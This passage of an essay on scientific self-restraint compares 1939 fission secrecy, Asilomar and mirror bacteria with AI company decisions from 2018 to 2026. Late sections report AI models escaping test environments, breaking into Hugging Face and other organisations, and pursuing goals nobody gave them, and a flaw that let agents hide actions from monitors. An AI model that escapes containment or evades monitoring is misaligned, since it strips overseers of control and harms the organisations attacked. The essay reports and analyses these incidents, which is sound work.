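The reasons people give for their own choices are more varied. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade released with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Concern for safety thus led Nanda to stay and Ladish to leave. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented among them, so the interviews can't show how common either choice is.

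Nanda's reason shows a second way a head count can mislead. The world is safer with him inside the company if he is right about his work, but if he is wrong, he may be lending his skill and reputation to a project he considers dangerous. People with the same motives can therefore fall on opposite sides of Epiphany's calculation, depending on a judgment about facts that nobody can yet check.

The bidding changed that calculation less than the sums suggest, because most of the researchers moved from one capability team to another, and the safety field neither gained nor lost many people. But Epiphany's minority needed the larger side to be divided, and each researcher who moved brought knowledge of a rival's methods, which leaves that side less divided than a list of competing companies would suggest.

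## Historical cases of scientists restraining their own research

Scientists who hold back their own research give up discoveries that a rival may then make, whereas the participants in the public-goods experiments gave up tokens worth very little. Physicists tried to hold back their research in 1939, as did molecular biologists in 1974. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent anyone from building mirror bacteria.

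### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany for England, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could set off two more atoms, and so on, perhaps releasing enough energy for a bomb. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries show their most dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the plan and suspected that he wanted the patent for money. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that nobody in 1934 had good reason to think the idea would work, because Szilard knew of no atom that behaved this way.

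Five years later, chemists in Berlin split uranium. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. By March 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris and physicists at Columbia University in New York, including Szilard and Enrico Fermi, had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction possible if there were enough of them. When Szilard first suggested secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!", but he later agreed to follow the majority.

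Szilard and his friends designed a scheme that asked physicists to give up as little as possible. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it, leaving only the French to agree.

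Joliot-Curie's group refused the pact in the first week of April. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group didn't expect everyone to keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. The French also hoped to develop nuclear power for industry and feared they would struggle to raise funds if someone else published first.

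The organisers had also made mistakes. Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie in February said only that a cable about secrecy might follow, and none came for eight weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy at all. Then an American news service wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already published the French result. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late.

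On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes began in both countries. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment that spring, which shows that an agreement can fail even when very few people are able to break it.

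The secret probably wouldn't have lasted long anyway. Once physicists heard about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). But the secret needed to last only about five months, because French, British and German scientists all stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September.

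### The second attempt

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. In April 1940 an admiral attending the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard had already held back a paper on how to build a reactor. He persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was in proof, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that explained, in effect, how to make plutonium. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations.

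In June two physicists at Berkeley published a paper describing an important step towards plutonium without realising its significance. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and he used the position to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. Within weeks his committee was screening all American research on the subject, without any help from the government and long before the United States entered the war.

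Breit succeeded partly because France was collapsing and partly because he had a better plan. He needed only the journal editors to cooperate, not every laboratory as Szilard had, and physicists could not easily break the agreement if no journal would print their papers. Breit also spoke for the National Academy, while the French had thought Szilard's plan was the private project of two refugees. Coordination therefore depended on who asked and how they organised it, as well as on how many people shared the goal.

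### What secrecy did to the German programme

The best-known withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few, and Columbia persuaded him to keep the figure secret. German physicists measured graphite in January 1941, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War.

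*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different explanation of the German decision. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data and finds that the best German graphite was a poor material for a reactor. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 for the purest American graphite. American manufacturers had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get.

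German scientists also knew more than the older story suggests. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon would absorb about as little as Fermi later reported. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the German graphite, and the German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the programme in early 1942. It concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to look for better graphite sooner, but it wouldn't have given them any. (Secrecy did some damage inside Germany, where the army distributed reports only to those who needed them. Walther Bothe, who had made the original measurement, apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly.)

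The plutonium paper may have mattered even less to Germany. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the idea themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner sent his paper to Szilard. Soviet scientists didn't, and learned of it through spies in 1943. But they also overlooked the Berkeley paper for three years after a leading journal published it, so they might not have noticed Turner's either.

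Katja Grace's case study of Szilard reached a similarly modest conclusion. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it found that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* gives one such reason, citing the historian Mark Walker's view that German officials and scientists thought nobody could build a bomb in time for the war.

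### How the government took over

Wellerstein describes how self-censorship gave way to government secrecy as control passed from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian agencies and, by 1943, to the army. Both the physicists who started the secrecy and the military planners expected it to be temporary.

Ord calculates that the American programme spent about \$15 million in its first three years of government support and about \$1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. In 1942 the War Production Board took over the largest graphite manufacturer's capacity within a week to supply Fermi. An individual physicist could no longer stop the project by refusing to take part. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to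 surrender, but the petition never reached him.

Credit for the bomb is hard to divide between people and the economy. The scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost, yet Ord thinks scientists were scarcer than money, because no country could train many more first-rate physicists in six years. The United States had gained some of its best when Hitler drove Jewish scientists out of Europe. But only an enormous economy could have carried out the rest of the work, which took just 0.4% of American GDP at its peak in 1944. A few people also helped to secure that money. The British had sent a report showing that a bomb was feasible, but the chairman of the American committee had filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and he and others persuaded Washington to act.

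### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine bacterial genes with the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that a student of Berg's described the plan at a workshop, and that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Critics worried that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might carry the tumour virus's genes into people, and Berg postponed the riskier experiments.

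By 1974 scientists could join DNA from almost any two organisms. In July Berg and ten other Americans published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until a conference could consider the risks. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the pause dismayed many scientists but everyone observed it. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They included 16 journalists and representatives of companies and government agencies, according to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*. The participants agreed that the research should resume under strict safety rules, though some well-known people among them objected.

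The agreement was easier to reach than Szilard's. Only a few laboratories had mastered the new techniques, and a large share of the leading researchers could meet in one chapel. Most worked at universities or public institutes. The pause delayed their work by at most about seven months, their rivals were waiting too, and they could expect to resume their experiments. They also had reason to fear that politicians would write harsher rules if the researchers wrote none.

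The US government then made the agreement harder to break. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required secure laboratories for others. Researchers who ignored them could lose their grants. Fredrickson notes that the NIH also funded work in Europe, including at two leading French laboratories. An organisation that funds most of the researchers involved is well placed to hold them to an agreement.

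The biotechnology industry barely existed when the pause began. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and the resulting patents earned about \$255 million. Genentech, the first company built around the technique, opened in 1976. Two years later it was racing a Harvard team to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required the Harvard scientists to use a high-security laboratory, so they travelled to a former biological-weapons centre in England. Genentech's scientists were exempt from that requirement because they built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and they won the race. If the discovery had come five years later, the pause would have had to include companies with a product to sell.

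The pause didn't end the argument either. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry public meetings, proposed laws and lawsuits. Congress never passed a restrictive law, and the rules loosened as scientists gained experience. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The researchers therefore never had to permanently give up anything valuable, which would be a much harder test of their restraint.

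The pause also did not reach everyone. The conference left biological weapons aside, and in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons organisation whose scientists later used genetic engineering. Berg wrote that everyone had observed the pause, but he could vouch only for scientists who worked in the open.

Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work as well. In 2004 he argued that the original had succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves and reached a solution before an entrenched opposition formed. More recent disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified food, often involved economic self-interest or ethical views that no conference could reconcile. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg added that most researchers in the 1970s had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for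 companies. By that standard, the leading AI companies of 2026 are much less well placed to restrain their own research than the biologists of 1974 were.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, and in principle someone could build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

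In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They recommended that governments prohibit research aimed at creating one and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror organisms would be safe.

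As at Asilomar, some of the people raising the alarm had their own research at stake. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell, partly with money from America's National Science Foundation. She gave up that goal after studying the risks. Unlike Szilard, she and her co-authors published their warning, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. This let other scientists check the argument, but it also pointed anyone who wanted a dangerous organism towards mirror cells.

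Scientists have since done more than governments. Participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 said nobody should create mirror life, and researchers debated the details later that year at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Neither the call nor the recommendation is binding. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the danger.

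The incentives around mirror bacteria favour restraint to an unusual degree. Building one offers little profit or military advantage, because its maker would be as vulnerable to it as everyone else. This is close to the situation in which game theorists expect cooperation to last. The project would also need years of funding before it produced anything, so a few public agencies and foundations could stop it by refusing to fund it.

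The agreement not to create mirror bacteria is more likely to fail over which earlier steps to allow. Mirror-image proteins could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who gave the warning wanted that research to continue. A mirror-image ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to creating a mirror bacterium.

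The agreement not to build mirror bacteria has so far held among people who couldn't have built one anyway, and it may weaken over time. Suppose each group able to build one has a 1% chance of trying in any year. With three such groups, the chance that at least one tries within ten years is 26%. If cheaper tools raise the number of groups to twenty, the chance rises to 87%.

### Why these cases prove little

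Only two of these cases are finished. If the 1939 plan counts as a failure and Asilomar as a success, a standard statistical calculation puts the true success rate between about 1% and 99%. Even that range assumes a random sample, but people remember these cases because something dramatic happened. Scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea may have left no record, and few people remember warnings that everyone ignored.

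The choice of examples also affects how well self-restraint seems to work. In 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop certain experiments on bird flu for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo before safety and public consent were settled. Three years later, one Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, broke that agreement and announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited.

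These cases don't isolate the effect of economic growth. Five major powers attempted the atomic bomb, which Ord therefore describes as something of a natural experiment, but they differed in much more than wealth. The United States had the largest economy, many refugee physicists and no fighting on its mainland, so we can't tell from its success which advantage mattered most. The pause on recombinant DNA research fell entirely within the 1973–1975 recession, but neither Berg nor Fredrickson suggests that hard times made biologists more willing to wait.

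Among these cases, the two attempts to keep fission research secret come closest to holding the economy constant. The first attempt, in 1939, failed and the second, in 1940, succeeded, but American output grew by 8 or 9% in both years, so growth can't explain the difference. The war or Breit's better plan might explain it, but two years are too few to separate their effects.

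## Case reports from AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Most people who build advanced AI, unlike the biologists of 1974, can hold back a line of research only by persuading their employer or by leaving, and they have tried both since 2018.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense use AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, under Project Maven. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. About 4,000 employees, fewer than 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out the next year. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms.

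Google had little money at stake in the Pentagon contract. It said the contract was worth \$9 million. According to internal emails obtained by reporters, the work might later have brought in \$250 million a year, still under 0.2% of the company's revenue. Losing even a few dozen good machine-learning researchers could have cost Google more than the original contract brought in. But the staff didn't stop the programme itself, because the Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, including Palantir.

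In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to give up its military contracts, but the company kept them. In February 2025, six years and eight months after making them, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI. A similar share of people had objected in 2018 and in 2024, so the size of the protests can't explain why only the first succeeded. By 2024 military customers were worth more to cloud companies, and Google had shown that it would dismiss protesters when it fired about 50 employees that April over demonstrations against a contract with the Israeli government.

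### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The term meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's leaders feared that a late race would leave no time for precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the promise corresponds to an enmity of zero towards a careful rival.

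OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the clause to apply, and it has never announced applying it. When it made the promise, it was a nonprofit funded by donations. A year later it set up a for-profit arm, which took \$1 billion from Microsoft. *OpenAI targets \$30 billion funding at \$1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a report that the company was seeking new investors on those terms. Honouring the promise would now mean asking investors to give up most of what they had paid for.

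### Anthropic's founding

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, announced in December 2020 that he was leaving. His sister Daniela and about ten other colleagues left around the same time, including several who had built GPT-3, then the best-known large language model. They founded Anthropic in early 2021 because they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle powerful AI properly. Donors who worried about AI provided much of the early funding. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led a \$124 million investment that May.

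Anthropic's founders hoped to make the whole industry safer, Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies could adopt the safety methods it published, and its good practices would attract talented people whom rivals also wanted. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Epiphany's able altruists can influence companies they never work for.

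Some independent evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety measures tied to how dangerous its models had become. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The British government was also an influence, since it had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

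The case against the founders is that they added a strong competitor to a race they considered dangerous. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of the chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic therefore gave up the chance to be first, and doing so may not have slowed the field.

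Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race induces others to race too. He considers the standard Anthropic sets still woefully inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can pull others upwards from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to get the job, which would give rival companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

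The race model gives a rough way to measure the objection. In its no-information case, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With $\mu = 2$ and enmity $e = 1$, two teams take every precaution. A third team lowers everyone's safety to two thirds, a 33% chance of disaster, unless its arrival also reduces enmity by a third. If a sixth team joined five others, enmity would have to fall by only a sixth to offset the added risk. Anthropic's entry did less harm the more competitors would have entered anyway, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies did enter.

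Nobody can observe a 2026 without Anthropic, but the company's effect on competition has lasted better than its effect on safety. Safety frameworks are promises that companies can rewrite, as Anthropic later did. Its business, meanwhile, has kept growing, and its annualized revenue was above \$65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops \$65 billion*. The founders have more clearly strengthened competition than safety. But if another competitor was going to emerge anyway, it was probably better to have one whose founders feared the technology.

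### Five days in November 2023

The people who stayed at OpenAI worked under a board that did not answer to investors. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it owed its duty to humanity so that it could put that duty ahead of profit in an emergency. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with it.

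Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to remove Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

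No other group of AI researchers has shown so much power so quickly. The directors had the legal right to act, but they would have been left with almost no staff. Many employees posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is close to Epiphany's thesis. The employees used their power to bring back the executive under whom OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and in doing so they broke the only mechanism for stopping the company.

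They also had a lot of money to lose. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of \$86 billion, about three times its value early that year. The sale was worth roughly \$1 billion, or \$1.3 million per employee if split equally, and it would have collapsed along with the company. Microsoft's offer removed the usual obstacle to a mass resignation, that whoever goes first takes the biggest risk. Safety researchers who wanted to walk out over a dangerous model would probably not have a rich company ready to hire them all, or a share sale that depended on the walkout succeeding.

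Money was one motive, but many employees also admired Altman, distrusted directors who wouldn't explain themselves, or signed because everyone around them was signing. The dispute was not clearly between caution and speed. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and the law firm that reviewed the removal later blamed a breakdown in trust. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Probably few employees knew this when they signed.

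Anthropic's founding may have affected the outcome of OpenAI's board crisis, because some of the people most likely to side with a cautious board had left OpenAI three years earlier. During the crisis, OpenAI's directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. A merger would have been close to what OpenAI's 2018 charter had promised, but the talks failed.

### The Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team and gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

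The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI later reported that its computing power grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so the promised share, about 0.04 gigawatts, was about 2% of the 2025 total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never came close to providing that share and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

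The team published research, including a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. But Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

The team's leaders had prestige and a public promise behind them, but they could apply pressure only by leaving, and a couple of dozen people could not put as much pressure on OpenAI as 700 had. They also needed chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for products or more capable models. In Epiphany's terms, the company had recruited the right people and then given them too little to work with.

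Former employees won a smaller concession from OpenAI in the same month. The company had been threatening to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped the threat within days and let him keep his shares.

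### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic, which hired Leike, had made a stronger promise than one of a share of computing power. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, almost two and a half years after the first version.

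Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report. Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it thought it was both leading the race and facing a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

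PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. In Askell and colleagues' game, a company that is careful alone likewise gains nothing from it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people believed. It could do little in the kind of race people feared, because Anthropic could revise it if rivals refused to match it.

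Anthropic also blamed politics, saying in a passage quoted by Firstpost that the policy environment had shifted towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", while discussions of safety had made little progress in Washington. The economy influenced this decision about safety through what governments wanted, and nobody at Anthropic suggested that a particular rate of GDP growth had made the pledge harder to keep.

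Twelve days before dropping the pledge, Anthropic raised \$30 billion from investors who valued it at \$380 billion. It gave no financial reason for the decision, but a company that might have to stop work at any moment would find it harder to sell shares.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with regular risk reports, some open to outside review. Two months later, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. More people can now look for danger, but Anthropic still decides what to do if they find it.

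### The staff letter of July 2026

Anthropic thought it couldn't stop by itself, and Hassabis had expressed a similar view about slowing down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies made the same point to the US government in an open letter. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. About as many people were working full-time on AI safety worldwide a year earlier, according to the most detailed public count.

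*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. Its signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, misdescribes the letter as an appeal to slow AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses the difference between preparing for a slowdown and calling for one. He thinks it explains the long list of names, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come.

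"Staff letter" is a slightly misleading description, because the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and three other Anthropic co-founders, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. They could have slowed their own companies' work, or at least tried to. They told the government, and one another, that they would prefer a slower race if the others joined in. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. As in Askell and colleagues' game, trust between companies helps only if a company can't gain by cutting corners while its rival is careful.

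The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach was better than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. These differences support Viliam_Bur's warning about altruists, although the signatories did agree on wording by leaving the hardest choices to others.

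They also made no threats in 2026, such as to resign or to stop work on a particular model, whereas OpenAI's employees had told their board in 2023 exactly what they would do if it refused. The letter included no requests to companies, which made it easy for them to endorse. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it at once, according to Gold, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

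### Pauses after security incidents

In the week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Over the next two months, companies held back some of their work, each time soon after something had gone wrong.

| When | What the company held back | What had happened | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks |
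| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks | Shelved |

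Axios reported the first of these in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic announced the second in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal uncovered the last, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

The September pause is the best documented. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI fixed what they found, barred its training systems from the internet and resumed training on 1 October. The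 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying some of the weaknesses had let agents move between systems and reach the live internet.

Eleven days was enough time to fix a list of faults, but not to do much about why the models kept trying to get out. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

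OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figure. The company kept selling its existing products, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to \$70 billion, up from about \$40 billion in mid-August. If that is even roughly right, OpenAI could afford to lose eleven days of training. Another break-in would have been harder to absorb while it was asking investors for \$30 billion, so OpenAI may have had financial reasons to pause as well as to keep training.

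Staff had asked for tools to slow the whole industry down but had not yet received them. The security failures led to pauses within days or weeks, but each company stopped only part of its own work and resumed once it thought it had dealt with the problem. The letter may have made those decisions easier to defend, though there is no evidence that it caused them.

### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

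On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) does not mention Coxon, but gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. First, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

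Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk. This argument matches the version of Wei Dai's example in which half of the safety work has to wait for advanced systems.

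Altman publicly agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the idea. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were sceptical of calls to slow down. Nvidia would lose chip orders if companies trained fewer large models.

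On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unlike the staff letter, it was able to bring in companies whose leaders did not agree that AI was moving too fast, because it set no limit on pace.

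Companies that want a joint limit also have a legal problem, because a court might treat competitors who agree to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful, according to UA.News. AI companies may need a new law before they can make a deal, whereas Breit's committee could screen every American paper on fission in 1940 without government help.

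The evaluators have received less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders some access, but not the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition therefore limits outside evaluation, which would let competitors check on one another.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

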